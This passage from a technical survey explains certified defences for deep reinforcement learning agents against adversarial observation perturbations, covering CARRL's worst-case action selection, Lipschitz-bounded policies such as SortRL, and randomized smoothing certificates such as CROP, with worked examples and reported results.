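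## CARRL: choosing the action with the best guaranteed value at run time

CARRL (Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep RL) changes only how a trained DQN agent picks actions and leaves the network as it is, whereas RADIAL-RL and WocaR-RL change how the network is trained. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) introduced the method, and *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) added proofs and more experiments.

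### The rule

If the observation is off by at most ε in each coordinate, the true state lies in a box of half-width ε around it. CARRL uses bound propagation to compute a guaranteed lower bound on each action's Q-value over this box, then takes the action with the highest bound.

Suppose action A's Q-value is 10 at the observation and ranges from 2 to 12 over the box, while action B's is 8 and ranges from 7 to 9. The ordinary DQN rule chooses A, and CARRL chooses B. If the true state is the worst one for A, A's Q-value is 2 and B's is at least 7. If the observation is accurate, B's Q-value is 2 lower than A's.

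A verifier would only report that the choice of A is uncertain. That may be enough for image classification, where a person can review the image, but an agent has to choose an action at every step.

CARRL's rule can undo the attack on the car from the first section, where errors of 0.15 produced the observation (1.15, 0.35) and made the car drive on when it should have braked. Over the box around this observation, braking is worth at least 1.2 and driving on at least 1.0, so CARRL brakes. It would also brake if the readings were accurate, and would then lose 0.1 compared with driving on.

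### The bound in closed form

Lütjens and colleagues use Fast-Lin, a linear relaxation that CROWN generalises. For each action it produces a linear function c·s + d that is never above the network's Q-value inside the box. The lowest value of this function is

Q_low(ŝ, a) = c·ŝ + d − ‖ε ⊙ c‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here ε is a list with one budget per coordinate, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and p sets the shape of the region that contains the true state. For a box, p is infinite and q is 1, so the last term is the sum of εᵢ|cᵢ| over all coordinates. For an ellipsoid, p and q are both 2, and the term is the square root of the sum of (εᵢcᵢ)². If all coordinates share one budget, p is 1 and the term is the largest εᵢ|cᵢ|.

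For the car, the coefficients of driving on are 2 and −2. With a budget of 0.15 for both readings, the formula subtracts 0.60 for the box, 0.42 for the ellipsoid and 0.30 for the shared budget. If the speedometer is exact, its budget is 0 and the formula subtracts only 0.30 for the box. Separate budgets are useful in robotics, where one observation may contain positions, angles and torques in different units.

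Everett and colleagues describe three variations:

- For Gaussian sensor noise, which has no upper limit, they suggest a budget of two standard deviations, for about 95% confidence. That figure holds for one reading. With two independent readings, both fall within the budget only 91% of the time.
- To favour actions that depend little on the observation, the agent can subtract a multiple of the width of each action's range from its lower bound.
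- For a policy network with discrete actions, the rule can use lower bounds on the network's raw scores (the numbers it turns into probabilities) instead of Q-values. These scores are a shakier basis. Adding the same amount to every score at one state leaves the policy unchanged, but it can change which action has the highest lower bound.

### Collision avoidance, cart-pole and Pong

In the collision-avoidance task, a simulated robot moves at 1 m/s towards a goal while another agent crosses its path. The robot chooses among 11 changes of heading and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Its DQN has two layers of 64 units. The perturbation affects only the other agent's measured position, so the perturbation budget is 0 for all other inputs. Each result is an average over five random seeds, with 100 trials per seed.

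The attack is a single gradient step towards the action with the lowest Q-value at the true state. The ordinary agent collided much more often under attacks of up to 0.23 m and under random noise of up to about half a metre. Raising CARRL's budget reduced collisions and also raised the reward, up to a budget of about 0.1 m for the reward.

In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns a reward of 1 per step, up to 200. In the 2019 experiment, uniform noise of up to 0.25 on every reading reduced the ordinary agent's reward from 199 to 141, and CARRL with a budget of 0.05 raised it to 180. In the later experiment, an attack of 0.075 reduced the reward from 200 to 105, and CARRL with a budget of 0.1 restored it to 200. The pole's angle is in radians, so 0.075 is about 4 degrees, and a run ends when the pole tilts by 12 degrees. These networks had two layers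 of only four units, much smaller than those in the Atari experiments.

For Pong, the attacker finds the ball in each frame and moves it down by up to 7 pixels, so an ordinary agent holds its paddle too low. CARRL runs the network once for every possible upward shift of the ball within its budget and takes the lowest Q-value for each action. With a budget of 7, this takes eight runs. The reward recovered as CARRL's budget approached the size of the attack.

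Everett and colleagues present the Pong test as evidence that CARRL can work on high-dimensional observations. But CARRL used no bound propagation there, and the agent knew that only the ball could move, and in which direction. Each observation has 28,224 pixel values, so if each could rise or fall by one brightness level, there would be around 3^28,224 images to try.

In another collision avoidance test, the observations were accurate but a hostile agent steered towards the robot. CARRL's caution about the other agent's position again reduced collisions, but its effect on the reward was smaller. The certificate does not cover this case, because the other agent behaves differently from those in training.

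The calculation is fast for small networks. On one desktop processor, CARRL took 0.68 milliseconds per cart-pole decision, versus 0.24 for the ordinary DQN, and 1.85 milliseconds per collision-avoidance decision, versus 0.30.

### Assuming too much or too little noise

The guarantee requires a budget at least as large as the true error, because otherwise the true state may lie outside the box, where the lower bounds may not hold. A larger budget keeps the bounds valid but makes the agent too cautious. Reward fell steeply at large budgets in all three tasks. In the collision-avoidance task, it dropped once the budget exceeded about 0.2 m. At 2 m, the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal, even though its observations were accurate.

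Running away can look best because of how the rewards are set. If every route to the goal leads to a collision for at least one state in the box, each route has a worst-case value of about −0.25, while fleeing has a worst-case value of about 0. CARRL then flees, however unlikely the collision is. Lütjens and colleagues compare this to the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot in a crowd finds no safe move and stops, and note that it could happen even with perfect Q-values. They suspect that inaccurate Q-values also contribute, because a large box includes states far from the training data.

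Under attack, the budget with the highest reward was close to the size of the attack, but under random noise it was clearly smaller. Everett and colleagues attribute this to their attack always putting the observation on the edge of the box, while random noise usually falls inside it. In one run with position noise of up to 0.4 m, the ordinary agent collided, while CARRL reached the goal with a budget of 0.1 m. CARRL had no guarantee in that run, because the true position could be well outside its box. The budgets that work best for random noise therefore tend to give no guarantee.

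Loose bounds are only part of the reason for the excessive caution. Everett and colleagues replaced Fast-Lin with a slower, tighter method that solves a linear program. For budgets below 0.1 m, the two versions chose the same action on more than 99% of steps and earned nearly the same reward, but they diverged at larger budgets. In Pong, the agent computes the minimum exactly, yet its reward also fell when the budget was larger than the attack, so the caution there comes from preparing for the worst case.

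Too much caution during training can have a similar effect. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, trained agents with varying degrees of risk aversion and computed lower bounds on their returns under perturbation. As risk aversion increased, these bounds first rose and then fell.

### What the certificate guarantees

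CARRL also gives a limit on how much worse its choice can be than the best action for the true state s, which the agent doesn't know:

best Q(s, ·) − Q(s, chosen action) ≤ highest upper bound of any action − lower bound of the chosen action.

In the example with A and B, the limit is 12 − 7 = 5. The limit is often looser than necessary. If the chosen action's value ranges from 5 to 20 and no other action's value exceeds 4, the chosen action is best everywhere in the box and the true loss is 0, but the formula gives a limit of 15.

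The rule also compares the worst cases of different actions even if they occur at different states, and it can give up a large gain at one state for a small gain at another. For example, suppose the true state is x or y. Action A is worth 10 at x and 2 at y, and action B is worth 4 at x and 3 at y. CARRL takes B because its worst case is 3 and A's is 2, although B is worth 6 less than A at x and only 1 more at y.

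All of these figures describe the network's Q-values, which may be wrong. The proofs assume training has found the Q-values of the best ordinary policy. Everett and colleagues suggest widening every range by α on both sides if the network is within α of those values everywhere. This does not change the chosen action, but it adds 2α to the limit on the loss. But nobody knows α for a trained network.

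Even perfect Q-values measure the return the agent would get if it saw the true state from the next step on. At the fork described in the last section, CARRL takes the left lane if the Q-values are the same throughout the box, although a later sensor error in that lane can make the car hit a wall. WocaR-RL's worst-case Q-values are meant to prevent this.

The consistency assumption of Li and colleagues would remove the problem, but CARRL would then have nothing to improve. If one action is best at every state in the box, its worst value is at least as high as any other action's, so CARRL and the ordinary rule agree when the bounds are exact and the Q-values are correct. CARRL can help only near states where the best action changes, and the assumption fails there.

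The certificate covers a single decision. With exact Q-values for the optimal policy under unperturbed observations, it can be extended to a whole run. If every decision is at most 5 worse than the best one, the discounted loss is at most 5/(1 − γ), or 500 at γ = 0.99. This bound is useless when the Q-values are around 10. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 at the same γ, every decision would have to be within 0.01 of the best one. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (2023) instead certifies the total reward of an episode, and contrasts this with CARRL's bounds at each step.

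### CARRL on a network trained for tight bounds

Oikarinen and colleagues class CARRL among methods for fixed networks, but it can also run on a network trained for tight bounds. Such training would help it a lot, because loose bounds can change which action it chooses. If action A is really worth at least 6 and action B at least 5, but the computed lower bounds are 3 for A and 4 for B, CARRL chooses B. In the collision-avoidance task, where the network has only two hidden layers, one action's lowest sampled Q-value at a large budget was 0.3, while its computed bound was 0.16. Bounds on an ordinary Atari network are far looser.

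Training for tight bounds would bring the computed worst values close to the real ones. If A's range shrank from 2–12 to 9–11, CARRL would take A again, and the limit on its loss would fall from 5 to 2. CARRL and the ordinary rule choose the same action whenever one action's lower bound is above every other action's upper bound, so CARRL would matter only on the remaining steps.

However, a network that is provably safe with the ordinary rule can become unsafe with CARRL. The table takes the two braking networks from the first section, the second of which is the kind that training on interval bounds favours, and gives the error sizes below which the car always brakes:

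| Network | Ordinary rule | CARRL |
|---|---|---|
| Braking = ReLU(s₁ + s₂), driving on = 2·ReLU(s₁ − s₂) | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Braking = 3·ReLU(s₂), driving on = ReLU(s₁) | 0.125 | 0.083 |

For the second network, with an error of 0.1 and the observation (1.1, 0.4), the ordinary rule chooses braking because its value is 1.2, compared with 1.1 for driving on. CARRL chooses driving on because its worst value is 1.0, compared with 0.9 for braking.

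The certificate for the ordinary rule covers observations within ε of the true state, but CARRL's bounds cover states within ε of the observation, which can be 2ε from the true state. If one action's range of values lies above all the others over all states within 2ε of the true state, both rules choose that action at every observation the attacker can produce. A network trained for use with CARRL should therefore be certified at twice the expected error.

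An attacker who knows CARRL's rule can look for such observations. The collision-avoidance and cart-pole experiments used an attack designed against the ordinary rule, so their results may overstate CARRL's robustness.

*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* also selects the action with the best worst-case value, but does so in training as well as at run time. Its Q-values are therefore those of a cautious agent under a simulated attack, which removes CARRL's mismatch between the policy the network learned to evaluate and the one the agent follows. But it searches a set of possible states instead of computing guaranteed bounds, so it provides no certificate.

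For a simplified version of the algorithm, the paper proves an upper bound on the loss from this caution. The bound is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)² times a quantity that grows with 2ε and with how sharply rewards and transitions change between states. If the reward changes by up to 1 per unit of distance, the bound at ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 is at least 3,900, while discounted rewards of at most 1 per step can total only 100.

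The paper's experiments suggest that the size of the set of possible states matters more than the cautious choice of action. In a grid world where the agent looks for gold and avoids a bomb, the full method scored 176 under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.5. It scored −71 when the agent used random samples from the whole box instead of the smaller set of states consistent with its past observations. In Pong with a budget of 15/255, replacing the cleaned images with samples from the whole box reduced the score from 19.3 to −21. An ordinary DQN with cleaned images scored 18.8, so the cautious choice added little in that game. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the whole-box version because its network was trained with the smaller set.

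## Policies with a limited Lipschitz constant

CARRL computes new bounds for every observation and every budget. If a single number limits how fast a network's outputs can change anywhere, a certificate needs only one subtraction and one division. That number is a Lipschitz constant. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·‖x − y‖.

For the perturbation box, the distance ‖x − y‖ is the largest change in any one coordinate (the l∞ distance). If a car's braking force has a Lipschitz constant of 3, a reading that is off by 0.1 changes the force by at most 0.3.

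In the first braking network, the Q-value of braking is ReLU(s₁ + s₂). If both readings rise by 0.1, this Q-value rises by 0.2, so its Lipschitz constant is 2. The Q-value of driving on, 2·ReLU(s₁ − s₂), rises by 0.4 if s₁ rises by 0.1 and s₂ falls by 0.1, so its constant is 4. The larger constant, L = 4, is valid for both Q-values.

### From the constant to a certificate

Let m be the lead of the top action's Q-value over the second-highest at the true state. An error of up to ε lowers the top Q-value by at most L·ε and raises any other by at most L·ε. The lead is therefore still at least m − 2Lε, and the action cannot change while m > 2Lε. The certified radius is

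r = m / (2L).

For the car, m = 0.5 and L = 4, which gives a radius of 0.0625. Interval bounds gave 0.083, and the exact radius is 0.125. The formula is looser than interval bounds because it uses the constant 4 for both actions. With the separate constants 2 and 4, the lead shrinks by at most 6ε, and the radius is 0.083, as with intervals. The lead itself, −s₁ + 3·s₂ near this observation, has a constant of 4, which gives the exact radius.

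Multiplying all Q-values by 10 multiplies both m and L by 10 and leaves the radius unchanged. A method can therefore fix L at 1 and train only for a large m.

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, connect smoothness to the return. Suppose that an observation error of size ε changes the policy's action probabilities by a total variation distance of at most L·ε. They prove that the return from any state then falls by at most

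2Lε/(1 − γ) · (R + γ·V),

where R is the largest absolute reward and V the largest absolute value of the unattacked policy. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and V at its maximum of 100, this is 20,000·Lε. That is the constant Andam and colleagues derived in 2026 as a correction to the bound of Zhang and colleagues, so the correct version predates the flawed one. If the policy's values never exceed 10, the limit is only 2,180·Lε. But with L = 1 and ε = 0.05 it still allows a loss of 109, when the largest possible loss is 110.

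The return bound also does not apply to a DQN agent that uses more than one action, because its action probabilities jump, so no finite L exists in a state space without gaps. The certificate m/(2L) avoids this problem because it uses the Q-values, which change gradually.

Russo and Proutiere found DDPG agents harder to attack than DQN agents and suggest that smoothness may explain the difference. A trained attacker with a budget of 0.07 cut performance by 30% on MountainCar with discrete actions and by 13% on the version with continuous actions. This evidence is indirect because they did not measure either agent's smoothness and the two versions have different kinds of actions.

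### Penalties that encourage smoothness

Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, add a penalty for changes of action within a small region around each visited state:

penalty = average over states s of [ max over ŝ in B(s) of distance(π(s), π(ŝ)) ].

For a policy with Gaussian actions, the distance is the squared shift of the mean divided by the variance, so the formula is almost the same as the SA-PPO penalty that Zhang and colleagues derived in the same month from their return bound. Shen and colleagues had a different aim, which was to narrow the search during training. They argue that physical systems change smoothly, so good policies for them are usually smooth too, and ruling out jagged policies leaves fewer candidates to search. For DDPG, they tried the penalty on the policy network and, in a separate version, on the Q-network,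 where it penalizes changes in the Q-value of a stored action.

Adding the penalty to TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, raised the average return on all four MuJoCo robots tested, with 10 policies trained per robot for 500,000 steps each. When the observations were perturbed on Swimmer and HalfCheetah, the returns of policies trained with the penalty fell more slowly than those of ordinary TRPO policies as the perturbation budget grew.

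None of this gives a certificate. The search may miss the maximum, as in SA-PPO with SGLD, and the penalty acts only around visited states. The perturbation test also used the attack that the policies had trained against, a ten-step search for the largest change of action.

Penalising the policy's gradient takes less computation because it needs no search. *DAMP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, penalises the squared gradient of log π(a | s) with respect to the state. For one Gaussian action, this averages to (slope of the mean)² ÷ variance. With a slope of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the penalty is 25, and doubling the standard deviation reduces it to 6.25 without making the mean smoother. The penalty also measures the gradient only at s, so it misses a jump a short distance away.

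Roboticists mostly use such penalties to stop robots from shaking. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) says that earlier humanoid work aimed mainly to reduce oscillation and usually applied the same limit in every direction of the input. In *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) explain that researchers moved from global to local smoothness because global smoothness made policies too inflexible. They find the original local penalty too weak in practice and redesign it. Their version let a four-legged robot move smoothly and handle sudden changes in the commanded speed, which certificates for observation errors don't cover.

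### Layers that guarantee the constant

The network's design can impose a hard limit on its Lipschitz constant. A linear layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor, its *norm*, and a ReLU cannot increase that distance. The product of the linear layers' norms is therefore a valid Lipschitz constant for the whole network. In the braking network, both linear layers have a norm of 2, so 4 is a valid Lipschitz constant.

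The product of the layers' norms can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the norms is 4. Each extra layer can widen the gap.

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that setting weights to zero can never raise a bound built from the layers in this way. The true sensitivity can still rise. For example, a layer with the weights 1 and 1 in its first row and 1 and −1 in its second stretches Euclidean distances by a factor of at most 1.41. Setting the −1 to zero raises this maximum to 1.62. The paper notes that its bound can be loose.

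### SortRL: layers that sort

*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, by Nie, Ji and colleagues, builds a policy for discrete actions, SortRL, from layers with an l∞ constant of 1. Each unit in a layer

1. adds its own learned number to every input,
2. takes absolute values,
3. sorts the results from largest to smallest,
4. adds them up with the fixed weights 0.7, 0.21, 0.063 and so on, each 0.3 times the one before.

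For example, adding the learned numbers −0.4 and 0.6 to the inputs 1.0 and 0.5 gives absolute values of 0.6 and 1.1, and the output is 0.7 × 1.1 + 0.21 × 0.6 = 0.896. If every input moves by at most 0.1, every absolute value and every entry of the sorted list also moves by at most 0.1. The weights 0.7 and 0.21 add up to less than 1, so the output moves by less than 0.1. Stacking layers preserves this property, and a policy made only of them has a certified radius of half its lead.

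Sorting is slow, because each unit has its own learned numbers and must sort its own list. In training, the program instead drops each entry at random with probability 0.3 and takes the largest that remains. The largest entry survives with probability 0.7, and the second-largest is the largest remaining with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the average equals the weighted sum.

Nie and colleagues could not train these layers directly with reinforcement learning. Absolute values are never negative, so the outputs drift upwards from layer to layer unless the program subtracts their average, which keeps shifting as the agent's behaviour changes. They therefore trained an ordinary DQN or PPO agent, recorded 100,000 game states with the actions it chose, and trained SortRL to imitate that agent, much as Fischer and colleagues trained their provable student.

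The network's scores can also be too close together for the imitation loss. With L = 1, a lead of 2/255 certifies a budget of 1/255, but converting the scores to probabilities gives the two actions 50.2% and 49.8%. A learned multiplier on the scores fixes this without affecting the choice of action. A second loss raises the lead wherever SortRL agrees with its teacher, until the lead reaches 2.2 times the largest budget the agent should withstand. Training needs no attacker and gradually shifts weight from imitation to this second loss.

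### SortRL's results

On the four Atari games, SortRL's clean returns are close to those of its DQN teacher. On RoadRunner, for example, it scored 43,697, compared with the teacher's 43,390. Under ten-step PGD at 5/255 on the same game, SortRL scored 40,905 and RADIAL-DQN scored 23,820. Nie and colleagues then used stronger attacks, including 30-step PGD, which lowered RADIAL-DQN's score at 5/255 to 7,195 but barely changed SortRL's. The table gives the returns under these attacks.

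| Game (budget) | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | Best agent trained on rising budgets | SortRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (10/255) | 19.3 | 17.1 | 33.4 | 33.1 |
| Freeway (20/255) | 20.0 | 7.9 | 21.2 | 27.2 |
| BankHeist (5/255) | 1,126 | 519 | 1,226 | 1,299 |
| BankHeist (15/255) | 16 | 0 | 962 | 1,194 |
| RoadRunner (5/255) | 985 | 7,195 | 42,490 | 39,924 |
| RoadRunner (15/255) | 0 | 0 | 25,325 | 32,433 |

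The comparison with SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN is uneven, because those agents trained at a budget of 1/255 and SortRL trained for larger budgets. The agents in the fourth column, which trained on gradually rising budgets, are a fairer comparison. SortRL performs about as well as they do at moderate budgets and better at the largest ones.

At a perturbation size of 1/255, Nie and colleagues report certification rates of at least 99.69% on all four games, whereas SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN each fell below 90% on one game. To make the video-game networks more flexible, they added two ordinary linear layers at the end, which have no built-in Lipschitz limit. Interval bounds cover these two layers. This can give a valid proof, because the perturbation changes each output of the sorting layers by at most ε, and the interval bounds then limit how far the final scores can move. But the appendix counts a state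 as certified when the best action's score leads the next by at least 2ε. If Nie and colleagues applied this test to the final scores, the reported rates may be too high, because the last two layers can change those scores by more than ε.

On Jumper, one of the ProcGen games, SortRL scored 9.10 on the training levels at every perturbation budget from 1/255 to 40/255. A certificate at 40/255 would explain the constant score, but the paper gives certification rates only for Atari at 1/255. Its attacks all follow gradients, which may work poorly through sorting layers. Testing with a gradient-free attack would help show whether the policy is robust or the attacks are weak.

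On the simple control tasks (CartPole, Acrobot, MountainCar and LunarLander), SortRL was compared only with the PPO teacher. At perturbation budgets of up to 0.2, SortRL's return fell much more slowly than the teacher's, especially above 0.1. Without perturbations, its return was slightly lower than the teacher's on MountainCar and LunarLander.

### Which layers work: pendulum and Pong

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, train Lipschitz-bounded policies directly with PPO. They use Euclidean (l2) distance, so their L is not comparable with SortRL's. If every pixel of an 84 × 84 image changes by one brightness level, the l∞ distance is 1 but the l2 distance is 84, so an l2 certificate gives only a weak guarantee over the l∞ perturbation box.

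The continuous task is to swing a pendulum up and hold it upright. The best policy flips the torque between its limits of −1 and +1 N·m at sharp boundaries. A policy with L = 4 smooths these boundaries and still scored −157, compared with −153 for an unconstrained network. An attack of size 0.11 can change this policy's torque by at most 0.44 N·m. Under this attack, and also with a sensor delay of 0.1 seconds, the constrained policy kept the pendulum up and the unconstrained one did not. A policy with L = 3 performed worse even without an attack.

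The Pong experiments compared four kinds of layer. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its norm. AOL rescales the matrix by a rule that takes less computation, and Cayley layers use matrices that leave all lengths unchanged. Sandwich layers limit the Lipschitz constant of two matrices and the ReLU between them as a unit, so a single matrix may have a norm above 1. The third column gives the steepest change that a gradient search found, which is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

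| Layer | Return, L = 10 | Steepest change found, L = 10 | Return, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | −19.4 | 2.8 | 14.8 |
| AOL | −16.9 | 3.0 | 8.9 |
| Cayley | 17.8 | 9.0 | 20.4 |
| Sandwich | 19.5 | 6.9 | 20.2 |

An unconstrained network scored 20.1, with a steepest change of 738. Spectral normalisation and AOL failed at L = 10 because their loose bounds force the network to be much smoother than the limit requires. Cayley layers come closest to the limit, but Sandwich policies played better and resisted larger attacks at L = 10. Barbara and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of functions that Sandwich layers can represent. Beating the Sandwich policy took an l∞ attack more than five times as large as beating the unconstrained one. These results were all measured under attack, and the paper does not report how many decisions it could certify.

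*Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) nevertheless uses spectral normalisation instead of a gradient penalty to remove rapid shaking from a robot's movements. The looseness of the bound may matter less there, since a generous limit can be enough for steady motion.

### What one global constant gives up

In the earlier example of an obstacle almost straight ahead of the car, the best steering command jumps from one side to the other. If steering runs from −1 to +1 and the policy's constant is 4 per metre, the obstacle's position must change by at least half a metre for the command to go from one extreme to the other. If the car needs half of its full steering to miss the obstacle, it hits any obstacle within about 12 cm of dead ahead, even with perfect sensors. A larger constant narrows this zone but lets sensor errors affect steering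 more everywhere else. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) makes the general point that one constant cannot suit all regions of the input and can rule out the best policy.

For a Q-network, a global Lipschitz constant can give a loose certificate. Moving one metre might change a Q-value by 100 near a wall, but by only 1 on an open road. The global constant must then be at least 100, so if the best action on the open road leads the next best by 2, the certificate covers observation errors of only 1 cm. The local constant of 1 would certify errors of up to a metre. A large global constant therefore does not mean that a policy is fragile, as *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) also notes for policies that imitate recorded behaviour. But proving a local constant requires bounding the network over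 a region around each observation, which is the computation that the global constant avoids.

With discrete actions, a policy can avoid much of this loss if its scores need not be Q-values. Where the policy chooses an action, that action's score can be the distance to the nearest state where the policy chooses something else. Everywhere else, the score can be minus the distance to the nearest state where the policy chooses that action. These scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1 whatever the shape of the regions where each action is chosen, and half the top score's lead over the second is exactly the safe radius. A policy can therefore switch sharply between braking and driving on with L = 1. This may be part of the reason why SortRL, which imitates actions instead of learning Q-values, keeps its clean return. But the construction does not show that training will find such scores.

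The certificate also adds almost no computation at run time. The agent already computes its scores, and half the lead gives a radius that covers all budgets, while interval bounds need a new calculation for each budget. The constant holds at every observation, including ones that never occurred in training. It does not help CARRL, though, because subtracting the same L·ε from every action's Q-value does not change which is highest.

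An agent can also get Q-values with a known Lipschitz constant without special network layers, by averaging them over random noise added to the observation. The constant shrinks as the noise grows, and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) uses this fact in its proofs.

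## Policies smoothed with random noise: certified radii and certified returns

Randomised smoothing averages a network's outputs over random noise and needs no access to the network's weights. The agent makes many copies of its observation and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy. It runs the network on all the copies, then takes either the action with the highest average Q-value or the action the network chooses most often. A small attack shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it still largely overlaps the distribution without the attack. The averages therefore change gradually, even where the network's own output can change abruptly.

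In the first braking network, the car brakes at readings of 1.0 and 0.5 because −s₁ + 3·s₂ is positive. With σ = 0.1, this quantity averages 0.5 over the noisy copies and has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √10 = 0.316, so the network brakes on about 94% of them. To produce a tie, an attacker must shift the readings until the average is 0, which takes a change of Euclidean length at least 0.5/√10 = 0.158. The smoothing certificate gives the same radius, which covers simultaneous errors of up to 0.112 in each reading. Interval bounds certified errors of up to 0.083, and the exact limit is 0.125.

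### The radius around a single decision

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, prove a certified radius for a DQN agent that acts on average Q-values:

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)].

q₁ and q₂ are the average Q-values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the network's lowest output is 0 and its highest is 1. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645. No attack with Euclidean length below r changes the action.

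The proof shows that σ·Φ⁻¹(q) has a Lipschitz constant of 1 for every action. The certified radius r is therefore half the gap between the two highest values of this quantity, as in SortRL. Suppose Q-values range from −10 to 10, the two highest averages are 3 and −3, and σ is 0.1. Rescaled to [0, 1], the averages are 0.65 and 0.35, so r = 0.05 × (0.385 + 0.385) = 0.039.

Increasing the noise raises the σ that multiplies the bracket, but it also blurs the observation and brings the Q-values closer together. The best σ depends on the game and the agent.

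Wu and colleagues estimate the averages from 10,000 noisy copies because they can't be computed exactly. At 95% confidence, each estimate has an uncertainty of 1.2% of the Q-range. This limits the certified radius to 2.25σ, even if one action has the highest possible value and all others the lowest. Running the network on all 10,000 copies took 2 to 9 seconds per decision on consumer graphics cards, which is too slow for an agent that acts several times a second. Using fewer copies would be faster but would give smaller radii.

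Wu and colleagues smoothed agents from nine training methods on Pong, Freeway, CartPole and a motorway driving simulator. On Freeway, the RADIAL agent reached a certified radius of about 1.6 at σ = 1, and the SA-DQN agents exceeded 2.0 at σ = 4 without playing worse. Changing every value of a full colour frame by 1/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.25, so these radii cover all the perturbations both methods trained against. However, σ = 4 is four times the whole brightness range, so Freeway may be simple enough for an agent to play well with very little information from the screen.

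On Pong, most agents could tolerate noise of only σ = 0.01 to 0.03. At σ = 0.03 the radius cannot exceed 0.07, while a change of 1/255 in every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame has a length of 0.33. Bound propagation certified every step of an SA-DQN agent against that change. The radius on Pong was low just after a serve and highest as the ball approached the agent's paddle, when the choice of action matters most.

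Smoothing barely helped agents trained normally, with slight Gaussian noise, or on attacked frames. On Freeway, more noise made them play very badly and barely increased their certified radii. Agents trained with the SA penalty or the RADIAL loss gained the most from smoothing.

### Lower bounds on the return

CROP also certifies returns by treating a whole run as one function, which takes the changes to all the observations as input and outputs the return. If an attacker can change each observation by a length of at most ε, the changes over H steps have a combined length of at most ε√H. The Lipschitz argument then gives a lower bound on the average return, but Wu and colleagues call this bound too loose for practical use.

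Their percentile bound works better. The agent plays many noisy runs without an attacker. The p-th percentile of its return under attack is then at least the p′-th percentile of those unattacked returns, where

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ),

and Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. With ε = 0.1σ and 500 steps, the last term is 2.24. For the median, p′ = Φ(−2.24) = 0.013, so the median return under attack is at least the return that separates the worst 1.3% of unattacked runs from the rest. With 10,000 runs, this method certifies nothing for ε above about 0.15σ, because the percentile it needs would lie below the worst run.

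In a deterministic game, CROP can instead search for the lowest return that any attacker could force. The radius formula also works for the third-best action and those below it. Suppose the rescaled averages are 0.8 for braking, 0.6 for swerving and 0.2 for driving on, with σ = 0.1. A perturbation must have length at least 0.029 to make the car swerve and 0.084 to make it drive on. At ε = 0.05, the search therefore follows one branch in which the car brakes and one in which it swerves. At every later state, it again follows a branch for each possible action. The lowest total reward of any branch is the lower bound on the return. CROP then raises ε to the next value at which a new action becomes possible and extends the tree.

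This is the exhaustive search that Oikarinen and colleagues avoided with their greedy worst-case reward. CROP shortens the search by merging repeated states and, in games without negative rewards, by abandoning a branch once its reward reaches the lowest total found so far. The search still took between a few hours and five days for 200 steps of an Atari game, and Wu and colleagues limited it to 10 steps on CartPole and the driving task.

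On Freeway, the lower bound was exact over a wide range of ε, because it equalled the return under a PGD attack. At ε = 1.2, the search guaranteed the RADIAL agent 2 points in 200 steps with σ = 0.75, but only 1 point with σ = 1. On Pong, the search gave a useful bound only for small σ and small ε. The bound applies only to the starting state where the search began.

Each radius in the tree holds with 95% confidence, and Wu and colleagues multiply these confidences, so the whole certificate holds with 60% confidence for 10 attacked states and 8% for 50. They argue that attackers can usually perturb only a few steps, but their threat model allows an attack at every step. A stricter confidence level for each radius would solve most of this problem. Even for a tree with a million states, an overall confidence of 95% would make each estimate's uncertainty only about 2.4 times as wide.

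### One budget for the whole run

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the attacker a single budget B for the entire run:

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B,

where δₜ is the change to the observation at step t. The attacker can spread the budget evenly or spend it all at the moment the ball reaches the paddle. The agent adds noise to each observation once and acts on that single noisy copy, so smoothing costs almost nothing at run time.

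The usual proof for an image classifier compares two Gaussian distributions of the same shape, one centred on the true image and the other on the attacked image. During a policy's run, however, the attacker can see the effects of earlier noise. If noise makes a car drift towards a wall in only some runs, the attacker can save its perturbation budget for those runs. The shift of the second observation then depends on the noise in the first, so the attacked distribution no longer has the same shape as the original and the usual proof fails. CROP's percentile bound has this gap and does not cover adaptive attackers, as the paper's appendix notes.

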